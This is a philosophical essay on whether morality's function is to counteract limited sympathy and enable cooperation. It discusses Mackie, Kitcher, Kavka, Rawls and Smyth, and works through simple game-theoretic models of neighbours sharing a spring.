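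Berker agrees that Mackie didn't reject moral values altogether. By his count, Mackie denies 46 times that there are objective values and 14 times that there are objective moral values, but never says there are no moral values. Lossau (2022), in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, accepts much of this evidence but thinks Mackie left open whether moral statements can do without the claim to objectivity. He points to a passage in which Mackie says this claim has become part of the "basic, conventional meanings" of moral terms. In Mackie's earlier work, the basic meaning of a sentence fixes what would make it true, so if this applies here, sentences containing moral terms would be untrue. Ridge's reading is hard to reconcile with this passage but makes better sense of the second half of the book.

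The functional account doesn't depend on who is right about this. If using moral words always means claiming objectivity, Mackie can recommend the same restraints without them. For example, he could tell the two households that a rule against pumping at night would leave them both with more water.

Brandon describes recommendations like this as hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they want a certain result. "If you want healthy rabbits, give them lettuce" can be true without any objective requirement to keep rabbits. Mackie can likewise say that people who want to live safely and cooperate with others have reason to support certain restraints. Nearly everyone wants these things, so the advice applies widely, but Mackie has to accept that it gives no reason to someone who doesn't want them.

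The functional account also supports Mackie's scepticism. He argued that objective values would be too "queer" to believe in, unlike anything else people know of. Hart thought this was a poor argument, since electrons are very strange too. He preferred Harman's argument that objective values, unlike electrons, don't help explain anything. The functional account strengthens Harman's argument by offering another explanation of why people believe in objective values. People need restraints that hold even when they would rather do something else, and children learn these restraints as simply binding, so it isn't surprising that the restraints come to seem part of the nature of things.

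Explaining the belief in objective values by its usefulness makes it weaker evidence that such values exist, but doesn't prove it false. A belief in tigers is useful to people who live near them, and it is also true. On his last page, Mackie considers whether exposing a useful mistake might be dangerous. He hoped that people could argue about concrete moral issues without appealing to objective values, but nobody really knows how a whole society would behave if it stopped believing in them.

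### One problem, many possible codes

In the soldiers' case the problem points to a single solution, that both stay, but most problems of living together don't. Suppose a village well can supply 12 buckets a day, but two households damage it by pumping without restraint and end up with 2 buckets each. Any rule that protects the well and gives each household more than 2 buckets is better for both. If two people live in one house and six in the other, an equal split between households gives each household 6 buckets, while an equal split between people gives the smaller household 3 and the larger 9. A rule that favoured the older household might give its two members 9 buckets and leave 3 for the other six people.

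All three rules solve the problem in that they leave both households better off than they would be without a rule. To choose among them, the households need something more, such as an idea of fairness. Otherwise they will bargain, and the stronger household will get more. The aim of counteracting limited sympathies doesn't settle the choice, because all three rules do that to some extent.

Still, the problem rules out many possible moral codes. A code that let people kill their neighbours or break any agreement they liked would leave them with the conflict it was supposed to prevent. This supports Mackie's view that morality is basically the same at all times, if "basically" refers to restraints on violence and deception and some respect for agreements and property. Brandon thinks the function of language limits what languages can be like in a similar way. Languages still differ enormously,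 and so could codes that all contain this core. The wider moralities built around this core vary even more, and may conflict with it, as when people think their religion requires them to persecute their neighbours.

Mackie also thought that the problem counted against utilitarianism. In his view, morality protects people from certain evils, and utilitarians inflate this sensible idea into a demand to maximise everyone's happiness, which he called an "ethic of fantasy". He objected partly that people with limited sympathies couldn't live by it. But morality is supposed to counteract limited sympathies, so they can't show by themselves how much morality should require. A stingy man might say that helping strangers at all is unrealistic. Mackie needs evidence about what people can learn to do, which may change with their upbringing and circumstances. He also objected that utilitarianism allows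 one person's happiness to replace another's, but this looks more like a moral conviction about fairness than something he could derive from the problem.

*Error and Ignorance in Ethics* raises a similar difficulty about courage. If Mackie says that any rational morality must have a place for it, he is making a value judgement, since a morality without courage wouldn't be inconsistent. He can answer that courage helps people achieve almost any aim, so they have reason to want it whatever else they value. That answer works for courage and probably for fidelity, but not for the choice between giving the larger household 9 buckets and giving it 3, because the two households want different things.

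## How much sympathy would remove the conflict

According to step 4 of the argument, scarcity and limited concern lead to conflict and lost cooperation. None of the five authors worked out how limited people's sympathies have to be for this to happen. Hume imagined people who cared about everyone as much as about themselves, but avoiding conflict may take much less sympathy than that, since a man can leave a stranger's water alone without caring about the stranger as much as about himself.

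To estimate roughly how much sympathy would remove the conflict at the spring, suppose each of the two households values an outcome by adding its own payoff to *s* times the neighbours' payoff. If *s* is 0, a household cares only about itself, and if *s* is 1, it cares about the neighbours as much as itself. Hashidate (2026) uses the same formula in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* to study altruism in the prisoner's dilemma. Here it is only an illustration, since none of the five authors treated sympathy as a number.

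Let *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* be the payoffs for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. (Capital *S* is a payoff and small *s* is the weight on the neighbours.) If the neighbours hold back, a household that also holds back values the result at *R* + *sR*, and one that pumps values it at *T* + *sS*. Holding back is at least as good when

*s* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

The top of the fraction is what the household gains by pumping, and the bottom is what the neighbours lose. If the neighbours pump, holding back is worth *S* + *sT* and pumping is worth *P* + *sP*, so holding back is at least as good when

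*s* ≥ (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a household needs an *s* of at least 2/3 to hold back when the neighbours do, and at least 1/4 when they don't. The table shows how three households with different levels of concern would value each outcome.

| | *s* = 1/10 | *s* = 1/2 | *s* = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Only this household pumps | 5 | 5 | 5 |
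| Only the neighbours pump | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Both pump | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Below 1/4, concern changes nothing, and the household pumps whatever the neighbours do. Above 2/3, it holds back whatever they do. Between 1/4 and 2/3, it holds back if it expects them to pump, because it doesn't want to make their summer even worse, but it takes advantage of them by pumping if it expects them to hold back. Game theorists call this chicken, and Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, point out that mutual cooperation isn't stable in it. If each household expects the other to hold back, both will pump.

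A threshold of two thirds is high. For the father in the example about Hume, *s* was only 1/10 for a stranger, and even the 0.6 for his wife was slightly too low. The figures are invented, but they suggest that ordinary affection may not be enough when the temptation is large.

A weak rule and moderate concern can together solve a problem that neither could solve alone. Suppose the village enforces a rule against pumping through contempt, which lowers a household's payoff by 1 unit if it pumps. A selfish household would still pump, because it would get 4 by pumping alone and 3 by holding back. But the level of concern needed to hold back when the neighbours do falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and a household with an *s* of 1/2 will now hold back whatever its neighbours do.

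The sympathy needed also depends on how payoffs are measured. Xu and colleagues use logarithms, so that a unit counts for more to someone who has little. If each household also gets 1 unit from a rain barrel, the payoffs become 6, 4, 2 and 1. With simple addition, a household still needs an *s* of 2/3 to hold back when the neighbours do. With logarithms it needs only about 0.29, because leaving the neighbours with only the barrel's 1 unit now seems much worse.

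### Concern and trust

With other payoffs, people who care about each other may still fail to cooperate because they don't trust each other. If the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0, a household needs an *s* of 1/3 to hold back when the neighbours do, but an *s* of 1 to hold back when they pump. A household with an *s* of 1/2 will therefore do whatever it expects the neighbours to do, and should hold back only if it thinks the chance that they will is above 2/3. Hobbes's distrustful households with plenty of grain faced a similar choice.

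Hashidate argues that when the fear of exploitation is greater than the temptation to exploit, the same people, with the same concern for each other, can end up either cooperating or not. Their beliefs about one another then matter more than how altruistic they are. Two households sharing a well in this situation don't need to like each other more, and a gauge that both can read might help them more than being urged to love their neighbours.

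### Weak concern and narrow concern

So far *s* has measured how strong a household's concern is, but concern can also be strong and narrow, like Hume's confined generosity. Suppose two villages of fifty people share the spring, and everyone cares about the others in his own village exactly as much as himself and not at all about the other village. Nobody is selfish, but each village behaves like one of the original households, and if each villager gets the table's payoffs, both villages will pump.

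Now suppose that each villager gives everyone else in both villages a weight of only 1/26. That is far too little to stop one villager from stealing from another, but just enough to make him want his village to hold back. When he considers what his village should do, he counts himself as 1 and its other forty-nine people as 49/26, for a total of about 2.9. The fifty people in the other village count for 50/26, or about 1.9. The other village therefore has two thirds of the weight of his own, exactly the proportion needed for him to favor restraint.

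The villagers in the first case care much more about others in total, but they are the ones who drain the spring. A little concern for everyone can do more for peace between groups than a great deal of concern for one's own side. This supports Hume's view that family affection is almost as dangerous to large societies as selfishness. Step 3 therefore combines two problems, too little concern and too narrow concern, that have different remedies. Teaching people to care more about those they already love makes narrow concern worse, if anything.

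### When everyone counts equally

If *s* is 1, each household wants the largest total for the two of them. With the original payoffs, they both hold back, so the dilemma disappears. But suppose that pumping alone brought 10 instead of 5, perhaps because one household could use the whole flow to irrigate a large field. The largest total is then 10, which they get only if exactly one of them pumps. If both hold back, they get 6 between them, and if both pump, they get 2.

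They can solve this by taking turns, and neither will want to cheat. The problem is like deciding which side of the road to drive on. Rogers uses that example in *Government Is Not a Necessary Evil* to argue that people would need some civil authority even if Adam had never sinned, since neither side is morally correct and they still have to settle on one.

Taking turns also seems fairer than letting the same household pump every year, but a concern for the total can't explain why, since the total is 10 either way. A similar problem arises when two patients need the same medicine and there is only one dose. Their love for each other may stop them from fighting over it, but it doesn't settle who should have it. Drawing lots would be a good way to decide, and it comes from an idea of fairness rather than from more sympathy.

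People who cared only about others would still have problems. Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, repeats an example that Vanderschraaf took from C. D. Broad. Perfectly selfless shipwreck survivors each leave all the food for the others, and everyone starves. They would do better if they agreed to divide the food. Vanderschraaf concludes that justice requires a moderate conflict of interests, whether or not the interests are selfish.

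Tebble thinks the deeper problem is knowledge. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge people need to cooperate is scattered among millions of them, often out of date within days, and sometimes impossible to put into words. So even complete altruists in a large society would need rules about property and exchange, because they couldn't otherwise find out what strangers needed or how to provide it. Morton (1996) similarly argues in *The disunity of the moral* that humans need shared norms because of their middling intelligence. Less intelligent social animals could get by on built-in routines, and more intelligent ones could work everything out from first principles.

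Altruists would need such rules for more than coordination, because kindness could tempt people to break them. A man who sees a tray of bread outside a bakery may want to give it to a hungry family, without knowing that the baker has promised it to a hospital. The rule against taking the bread requires him to restrain a generous impulse, and it protects patients he doesn't know about. Tebble seems right that full concern for others wouldn't make such rules useless. But he goes too far in claiming that limited knowledge, rather than limited affection, explains the need for justice, because people also need rules to restrain a thief who knows whose bread it is.

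### Kavka's angels

Altruists can also disagree about what is good. James Madison, a framer of the United States Constitution, wrote that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. The philosopher Gregory Kavka denied this in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995). He notes that Marxists who expect the state to wither away share Madison's assumption, as do libertarians who think the state's only job is to stop people from violating each other's rights.

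Kavka's angels have excellent motives but make mistakes, and they may disagree about the scope of moral principles or how to apply them. For example, one angel thinks they must build the dam that would save three villages from drought but flood a fourth, and another thinks building it would be a terrible injustice to the fourth. If each scores the outcomes by how well they serve what he believes is right, giving 5 to getting his way, 3 to a compromise, 1 to an endless dispute and 0 to giving in, the payoffs are those of the original dilemma. Greater sympathy for the villagers won't help, because both angels already care about all of them.

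Kavka thought that a society of angels who like to compromise would be vulnerable to a few who settle only on their own terms. The uncompromising ones get their way more often, and others learn from their success, until compromise dies out. He thought the learners need not be acting immorally, because an angel can behave in more than one way and still be an angel. He also considered "avengers", whom he compared to the animals in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that bear grudges against cheats. He thought the population might flip between avengers and uncompromisers over the very long run.

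Much depends on an assumption Kavka mentions in a footnote, that how people behave in disputes doesn't affect how many they have or with whom. In a real village, people would soon avoid a neighbour who never gave way, and the compromisers would do well by dealing with each other.

Kavka argues that the angels couldn't rely on an arbitrator to settle their disputes either, because an angel who values something else more than keeping agreements either won't promise to accept the decision or will break the promise when enough is at stake. If someone forces the angels to comply, they in effect have a government. Baxley similarly argues from Kant's philosophy that even morally autonomous angels would need a state to protect their external freedom.

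In *Why not anarchism?*, Brennan and Freiman (2022) argue that fully just people wouldn't need a state. They doubt that zealots who disregard everyone else are morally perfect. Even if such zealots are, they would also want to control the government, so creating one would give them something more to fight over. If they would peacefully accept losing an election, they could also accept a decision made without a state.

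This seems a good reply to Kavka's conclusion about government, but it leaves his point about conflict mostly intact. Brennan and Freiman's peaceful anarchists still have customs, rules and arbitrators, and they keep the peace because they care more about peace than about winning. That is a moral disposition distinct from sympathy, and the angels who disagree about the dam need it as much as anyone.

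### Rawls and the circumstances of justice

In section 22 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls includes disagreement among the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which rules of justice are both possible and needed. Some of these conditions are facts about people's situation, such as moderate scarcity and roughly similar powers. Others concern the people themselves, who have different plans and ideas of what is good, and whose knowledge and judgment are limited.

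Rawls asks what principles people would choose in the original position, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, they don't know their own characteristics or social circumstances. He assumes that they are mutually disinterested, taking no interest in one another's interests, but says this doesn't make them egoists. For example, one person might want all the stone in a quarry for a hospital and another might want it for a temple. Neither wants the stone for himself, but they need a rule as much as two people who want to build themselves mansions.

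This shows an ambiguity in *s*. Caring about someone's welfare doesn't always mean wanting him to get what he wants. The hospital builder might love the temple builder and still think the temple is a waste of stone. As Tebble reports, Rawls agreed with Hume that disputes about justice wouldn't arise among saints who all shared one religious ideal. But saints with different ideals can bitterly oppose each other, and Rawls wrote that benevolence is "at sea" when the people we love want incompatible things.

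G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher and critic of Rawls, thought that if disagreement is enough to cause conflict, scarcity doesn't matter either. Tebble agrees and imagines a land of plenty with three religious groups. One requires a certain place of worship, another requires a different one and forbids the first, and the third forbids them all. More building materials wouldn't settle their dispute. This shows that conflict can occur without scarcity, but scarcity can still explain some conflicts. If people fought over bread but agreed about everything else, having plenty of it would end the fight.

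### Sandel's objection

Michael Sandel objected in 1982 to Rawls's claim that justice is the first virtue of social institutions. He compared justice to physical courage in a war zone, which is valuable only because conditions are bad. Within a close family or community, affection and shared understanding can take the place of justice. On this view, justice is a remedy for weakened fellowship, and people would be better off if they needed less of it.

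Tebble collects several replies. Thomas Aquinas and Neera Badhwar held that people who share an ultimate goal can still disagree about how to pursue it. For example, parents who agree on giving their children a good education may quarrel over which school is best. Simon Caney adds that modern societies are too large to resemble close-knit groups. He also distinguishes between not claiming a right and not needing it. Friends rarely demand what they are owed, but they may need to be able to when the friendship goes wrong.

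Caney's best examples are people who never complain. An office worker cheerfully does all the unpleasant jobs, though he knows he has an equal right to the better ones, and a housewife does all the chores without asking whether this is fair. Susan Moller Okin made a similar point about marriages in the days when husbands controlled their wives' property. Even if a husband was so generous that his wife never had to ask for her share, we can't judge the marriage without knowing whether she would have been entitled to it.

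The functional account is compatible with much of what Sandel says. If morality exists to solve a problem, people would need less of it if the problem were smaller. That doesn't make morality less valuable, just as dentistry is no less valuable because it would be pointless if teeth never decayed. But Caney's housewife is a difficulty for the account, because her family has no conflict and cooperates very well. On the mutual-advantage version, it is hard to say what is wrong if everyone gains and nobody wants to change the arrangement. On the amelioration version, one can object that her life is worse than it should be. This objection works if she is tired or has given up things she wanted, but if she is perfectly content, it has to rest on an idea of fairness that doesn't come from preventing suffering.

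### Plenty and rank

Abundance may be no easier a way to end the conflict than sympathy, because wants can grow along with supplies. If the spring produces twice as much water, but the households put in gardens and baths and want three times as much, they are shorter of water than before. This is consistent with Hume, who imagined more than the greediest person could want, but it means that getting richer may never bring people to that point. Greater wealth can still make their quarrels less dangerous, since people are less likely to kill each other over water for baths than over water they need to drink.

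Growth helps even less with goods of rank, which people value because others don't have them. Suppose two men each want the seat of honour at a festival, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it and nothing to the other. If neither tries to outdo the other, the village draws lots and each can expect 5. If only one spends 2 units on a splendid feast, he gets the seat and ends up with 8. If both do, the village still draws lots and each can expect 3. The two men face this prisoner's dilemma however large the harvest is.

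The men's concern for each other could end the conflict, but only if it were very strong. With these payoffs, each man needs an *s* of at least 3/5 to give up the feast, whatever the other does. If a feast uses up only 1 unit, he needs at least 4/5. The less a feast uses up, the closer *s* has to be to 1, because nearly everything one man gains is a loss to the other.

Some people care about their rank in everything. Rawls set this problem aside by assuming that the parties who choose his principles feel no envy. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, explains that these parties don't compete with one another or measure their own well-being by comparison. Without that assumption, *s* can be negative. If the two households care only about being ahead of each other, *s* is −1, and each values an outcome at its own payoff minus the neighbours'. Each household then values holding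 back together at 0, the same as pumping together. A rule for sharing the spring would triple each household's water, but neither would think itself better off.

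## Whether morality has a function, and whether this is it

Shared rules and dispositions may reduce conflict even if reducing conflict isn't what morality is for. A wide river may keep two tribes at peace by making it hard for them to reach each other, but peace isn't the river's purpose. Getting from step 5 of the argument to step 6 therefore requires explaining what makes a useful effect a function.

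People use the word "function" in at least three senses. Suppose a lord dug a moat to keep attackers out of his castle. Keeping them out explains why the moat exists, but four centuries later its main effect is to attract tourists. The town council might also reasonably give it a new purpose, such as holding floodwater. Smyth (2016), in *The function of morality*, draws a similar distinction between the effect that explains why something arose or lasted, the effect it tends to have, and what it ought to do.

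Something can have a function in the explanatory sense without a designer. Cain (2019), in *What is the Function of Morality?*, imagines a hunter-gatherer who copies a neighbour's way of skinning small game and gets it slightly wrong. The new method happens to be faster and waste less meat, so other people copy it. Saving time and meat explains why the method spread, though nobody invented it for that purpose. Morality could have acquired a function in the same way, or through biological evolution.

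Warnock's argument doesn't depend on history, since fairness could make the human predicament less bad however fairness began. But he wanted to understand the moral evaluation that people already practise, so his argument does require that this practice have roughly that effect now. Otherwise he would be suggesting a new use for it, like the council with the moat.

Mackie needs different senses of "function" for different parts of his theory. When he says that people may have to remake morality, he is thinking of the purposes they could reasonably give it and of the effects that patriotism, for example, has today. But morality's usefulness can explain people's belief in objective values only if that usefulness helped the belief arise or survive.

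Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, needs all three senses. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that morality arose as a solution to a particular problem, that solving this problem is still its primary function, and that people can judge a change in morality by how well it serves morality's functions.

### Kitcher's ethical project

Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, describes ethics as a social technology that people have worked on together for most of human history. Adams (2012), in *Genealogies of Ethics*, thinks this idea is Kitcher's most useful contribution. The technology solves a problem that comes from the limits of psychological altruism.

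A psychological altruist changes its wishes, emotions and intentions in response to those it perceives in others. Suppose a woman who finds a honeycomb would want to eat it all if she were alone, but wants a hungry companion to have half if he is with her. She is a psychological altruist towards him if she wants this because she sees that he is hungry, and not because she hopes for a favour later.

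Altruism of this kind can be limited in its intensity (how much weight she gives to what her companion wants), its range (whom she responds to at all) or its scope (the situations in which she responds), a distinction Kitcher (2012) draws in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*. She might share honey with her sister but not her cousin, and with neither in a famine. The number *s* in the calculations about the spring measured intensity.

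Kitcher thinks our distant ancestors lived much as chimpanzees and bonobos do now. They had enough altruism to live in groups mixed by age and sex, but not enough to do so smoothly. They often failed to respond to what others wanted, perhaps because the others belonged to a rival coalition or because something tempting was within reach. These altruism failures, as he calls them, led to fights, and the animals then had to spend a long time grooming each other to restore peace.

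Humans found a better remedy when they acquired a capacity for normative guidance, which at first was just the ability to tell oneself "Don't do that!" when about to do something that would cause trouble. The earliest motive for obeying was probably fear of the others in the group. More successful groups added pride, solidarity, and awe of ancestors and gods, and so gradually built up a conscience. Kitcher thinks the first rules were to share and not to start fights.

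He is more confident about some parts of this history than others. People certainly had written rules by 5,000 years ago and had none in the remote past. Where the evidence is too thin to show how they got from one stage to the next, he tries only to show how they could have done it without divine revelation or the discovery of moral facts.

As people solved the original problem, they created new ones, and morality acquired further functions. People who had agreed to share food had a reason to produce more of it, so they divided the work and began to trade with other bands. Trade required them to protect some outsiders, and specialised work required them to teach industry and courage to the young. Eventually they wanted to develop their talents as well as to have enough to eat. Kitcher compares this to transport, where faster vehicles created a need for better roads, traffic signals and insurance.

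Functions can conflict. Faster journeys may be less safe, and a society that gives its most talented members every opportunity may neglect the others. Kitcher doesn't think there is a formula for settling such conflicts, so people have to work them out by discussion. His example of progress is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who felt uneasy when his employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of a slave woman. He drew it up anyway, and became sure that slavery was wrong only after long discussions with others. Kitcher thinks Woolman's achievement was to start a conversation that eventually led people to see their neglect of what slaves wanted as an altruism failure. He doesn't think Woolman discovered a moral fact the way Röntgen discovered X-rays.

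### Remedying failures or avoiding their costs

Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, accuses Kitcher of confusing two functions. One is to avoid the harmful social effects of altruism failures, such as tension, violence and time spent making peace. The other is to remedy the failures themselves, whether or not that is the best way to avoid those effects.

Suppose a landowner can keep his villagers from rioting either by giving them 100 sacks of grain a year or by spending 40 sacks on guards to frighten them. If morality's function is to avoid unrest, a code that tells the villagers to obey the guards fulfils it with less grain. If its function is to remedy altruism failures, the code doesn't fulfil it at all, because the landowner still ignores what the villagers want. According to Buchanan, Kitcher says that such repressive rule treats only the symptoms of altruism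 failures and so isn't even part of the ethical project. But if people first adopted rules to get rid of those symptoms, it is hard to see why using repression to do so shouldn't count.

Buchanan traces the confusion to Kitcher's assumption that early humans lived in small bands that needed every adult's help, so that any adult could threaten to stop cooperating. Ignoring anyone's wishes then had bad consequences, and people could avoid the harmful effects of altruism failures only by remedying those failures. The two functions separated when some people became powerful enough, as the landowner is, to ignore others safely.

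This leaves Kitcher with a dilemma. If he starts with people who only want to avoid trouble, he explains morality by something that isn't moral, as he intended, but he doesn't explain why morality's function today is to respond to everyone's wishes. If he starts with people who value responding to everyone's wishes for its own sake, he has already assumed a moral commitment.

Kitcher replies that he assumes no such commitment. He compares limited altruism to a parasitic infection, which doctors have to treat at its source because its effects are so widespread. He says early humans took everyone's wishes into account because they needed one another, not because they were following an ideal of equal concern. He also defends his belief that early bands were fairly equal. Buchanan had doubted this because women have low status in some small societies. Kitcher relies partly on studies of the !Kung,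 hunter-gatherers in southern Africa who go to great lengths to keep anyone from rising above the rest.

This is a good answer to the charge that he starts from a moral ideal. But it doesn't explain why the function would have survived the loss of equality, since the landowner doesn't need each of his villagers the way members of a band needed each other. Buchanan suggests two possible explanations. People may have reflected on their rules and come to value considering everyone's wishes for its own sake, or societies that considered everyone's wishes may have done better than those that relied on repression. The second is a testable claim about history. The first seems plausible, but it means that moral reasoning, as well as the original problem, helped determine what morality is now for.

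The dispute is closely related to the choice between the mutual-advantage and amelioration versions of the functional account. Buchanan's social costs are things like unrest. If the villagers' hunger also counts as a cost, the guards don't prevent it, and Warnock can say that the landowner's arrangement fails. But he can say this because he gave morality the purpose of relieving anyone's suffering, not because he found that purpose in its history.

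### Language, axes and children

Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, think Kitcher has picked the wrong problem. He suggested that the ethical project began at least 50,000 years ago. They argue that norms must be much older, because humans couldn't have solved several earlier problems without them.

One of these was technology. Our ancestors took more than a million years to get from the hand axe to an axe with a handle, and Braddock and Rosenberg doubt that the idea was too difficult for them. Someone who spends his days improving axes finds less food, and other people can copy his invention without giving him anything in return. Without norms that reward him for teaching it, the idea may be lost when his family dies out. Language needed norms too, since listeners would have little reason to trust the first few words if speakers often used them to deceive.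 Human children are born in quick succession and depend on adults for years, so people also needed to share the work of looking after them.

Kitcher answers that 50,000 years was only a minimum and that he would be happy with a much earlier date. He also thinks altruism failure was part of all these problems. A toolmaker who lets his neighbours' children grow up without learning how to make an axe has failed to respond to their needs.

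Kitcher's answer works well for teaching and child care, but less well for signals. Two hunters who care deeply about each other will still lose the deer if one whistles to mean "wait" and the other takes it to mean "run". Their problem is ignorance rather than a lack of altruism. Kitcher says only that a lack of responsiveness is typically behind failures of coordination, which allows for such cases. If they occurred, some of the earliest norms probably had other functions, which makes it harder to say that morality had one original purpose.

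### Inferring the present from the past

Smyth grants, for the sake of argument, that morality evolved because it helped people to cooperate. He denies that this is good evidence of what it does now. His argument runs like this:

1. A thing can perform a function only under certain outside conditions. He calls these enabling conditions.
2. Its origin is therefore good evidence of its present function only if the enabling conditions that held then also hold now, and have held in the recent past. He calls this requirement Continuity.
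3. On the standard evolutionary accounts, morality arose in isolated groups of about 50 to 150 people who met face to face, were short of resources, and could come to grief if a few of them were selfish.
4. Modern Western societies don't meet these conditions.
5. The standard accounts are therefore weak evidence that morality now has the function of promoting cooperation.

He illustrates the first two premises with polar bears, whose white fur hides them only because their surroundings are white. If the bears moved to the Amazon and kept their white fur for a thousand generations, something other than camouflage would have to explain why. A landscape painted white would work as well as snow, so the conditions have to be the same only in the respects that matter for the function.

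Group size is one of the conditions that Smyth thinks has changed. The households at the spring had a selfish reason to be honest only because they expected more summers together. Let *w* be the chance, after each summer, that they will share the spring again. If both are honest, each household gets 3 a summer, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). A household that cheats from the start gets 5 the first summer and 1 each summer after that, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty does at least as well when *w* is 1/2 or more. In a band of 50 people who rarely leave, *w* is close to 1, but for a tourist and a taxi driver in a large city it is close to 0. Smyth reports that the political scientist Robert Axelrod's models of cooperation require the chance of meeting again to be at least 0.5, and for some results as high as 0.994.

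Resources are also less scarce than they once were. Richard Joyce, another philosopher who thinks morality evolved to help people cooperate, argues that moral judgments stop people from giving up a large benefit later for a small one now. Smyth thinks this would have mattered enough to drive evolution only when such mistakes could kill people. He estimates that the average European now has roughly 50 times the resources of our ancient ancestors, and modern economies even depend on people spending most of what they earn.

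A defender might say that morality made modern life safe, which shows how well it works. Smyth replies that it may have made itself unnecessary. States that catch and punish cheats, and industry that produces plenty of goods, could now be meeting the needs that morality once met. Morality may also have acquired new functions, just as some plants that first used resin to repel animals later used it to attract pollinators. Smyth cites a study by Timothy Ryan, which found that American politicians who reject compromise in moral language are more likely to win elections. If that partly explains why morality persists in politics, one of its present functions may be to keep people divided.

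A good reply to premise 2, at least as Smyth applies it, is that the conditions something needs in order to arise may differ from those it needs in order to work. A new language probably has to start among people who talk to each other every day, but two strangers who will never meet again can use it to give directions. Similarly, guilt about cheating might have evolved only in small groups and still keep a taxi driver honest in a city. It may even be more useful there, because his passengers can't easily find out what he did last week. The difference between the two sets of conditions is easy to miss in the polar bear example, because a white background explains both how the fur arose and how it works.

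Smyth's point about police and markets also proves less than it seems to. As Warnock argued, police who take bribes can't keep order, and buyers can't inspect everything they pay for. Smyth considers the view that morality is a safeguard used only when the old conditions return, and says that nobody he criticises holds it. But a safeguard has a function even when it isn't in use, and the conditions that matter return in small ways every day, whenever someone could cheat and nobody is watching.

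These replies give reasons to think morality still helps people cooperate, but they rely on evidence about the present rather than on ancient history. So Smyth is right that ancient history isn't enough by itself. He says defenders could use recent social history instead. His argument is most damaging to Kitcher, who treats the present human situation as similar to the original one, and hardly affects Warnock, who never relied on ancient history.

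It is unclear whether morality would keep its authority if it lost its function. Braddock and Rosenberg imagine a future in which a source of energy such as cold fusion ends all scarcity and altruism failures do almost no harm. They expect most people to think that moral norms would still be correct. On Kitcher's theory, the norms would serve no function, and people might forget them. This is awkward for someone who thinks that moral norms are right because of what they do, but not for someone who thinks only that their function explains why people have them.

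### Whether moral judgment makes a difference

Cain doubts that morality was for cooperation even in the distant past. He argues against the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks early humans began foraging in pairs some 400,000 to 500,000 years ago because they couldn't survive alone. In Tomasello's account, each partner needed the other to be fit and well fed, so neither had much reason to cheat. By reflecting on their work together, they came to see each other as equals who deserved a fair share. Much later, when people formed larger groups, they turned this attitude into rules for everyone.

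Cain starts from the premise that moral judgment can have this function only if it made our ancestors cooperate better than they would have without it. He adds that, on Tomasello's account, they already had selfish reasons to cooperate. Suppose a man finds a rabbit in a trap that he set with his partner. Eating it alone would be unfair, but it would also be stupid, because a hungry partner is less use on the next trip and may leave if he finds out. Moral judgment would then be redundant, because self-interest already gives the man enough reason to share.

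Joyce answers that people often fail to do what they know is good for them, like a man who has another glass of wine the night before an early start. Moral judgments involve emotions such as guilt, so they may be harder to ignore than a prudent plan. Cain doubts that these judgments are powerful enough. He says people talk themselves out of inconvenient ones, for example by deciding that a charity would waste their money. He also cites an experiment in a university common room, where people put considerably more into an honesty box for tea and coffee when the notice above it showed a pair of eyes than when it showed flowers. He thinks they were protecting their reputations rather than acting on principle.

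Cain's last argument is that conventions could do the job better. He queues like a British person even in countries where nobody else does, and finds it almost painful to stand on the left of an escalator. If conventions influence people this strongly, he argues, a convention of helping the unfortunate would work without anyone judging that helping them is good.

Tomasello's defenders can reply that morality can have a function even if it does better than self-interest only occasionally. Suppose morality and self-interest favor the same action on 95 trips out of 100, and a purely selfish partner cheats on the other five. After 14 trips, the chance that he has cheated at least once is slightly over half. People who can choose their partners will prefer someone who wouldn't cheat, and Tomasello thinks early humans did choose their partners. Moral judgment could have spread because it mattered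 in a small number of cases.

The honesty box is also weak evidence against morality. A reputation for not paying is bad partly because other people think not paying is wrong. If nobody made moral judgments, people would have less to fear from the eyes. The experiment may show that other people's moral judgments affect someone's behaviour more than his own do, but moral judgment would still be helping people cooperate.

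The argument about conventions works only on a narrow view of morality. Cain says moral agents must act for moral reasons, such as a sense of obligation. Mackie's soldier, who stays at his post because he would be ashamed to run, might not meet this standard, but his sense of honour is the sort of disposition that step 5 is about. And people need no strong motive to stand on one side of an escalator, but sharing food in a famine requires a much greater sacrifice, and a convention of doing so would probably not last long if nobody resented those who broke it.

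### Cooperation in 60 societies

Curry, who had earlier sorted cooperation into four types, tested a more detailed version of his theory with Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), they searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour that they classed as cooperative: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's possessions. In 961 of the 962 cases where the text indicated whether people thought the behaviour was morally good or bad, they thought it was good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign of dominance.

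*Moral Universals* (2024), by Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry, extended the work to another 196 societies, for a total of 256. They used a computer to count words associated with each of the seven kinds of behaviour, and again found most of the seven in most societies. This method covers far more text than careful reading does, but it is a cruder guide to what people approve of.

These results make it hard to claim that societies differ completely about what is good. But they don't show that morality as a whole is about cooperation, because the researchers looked only for approval of cooperation, not for everything people approve of. Suppose a society has 100 moral rules, of which 20 require cooperation and 80 concern food and ritual. The 20 could count in favour of the theory without the other 80 counting against it. A better test would be to take a sample of all the society's moral rules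 and count how many help people cooperate.

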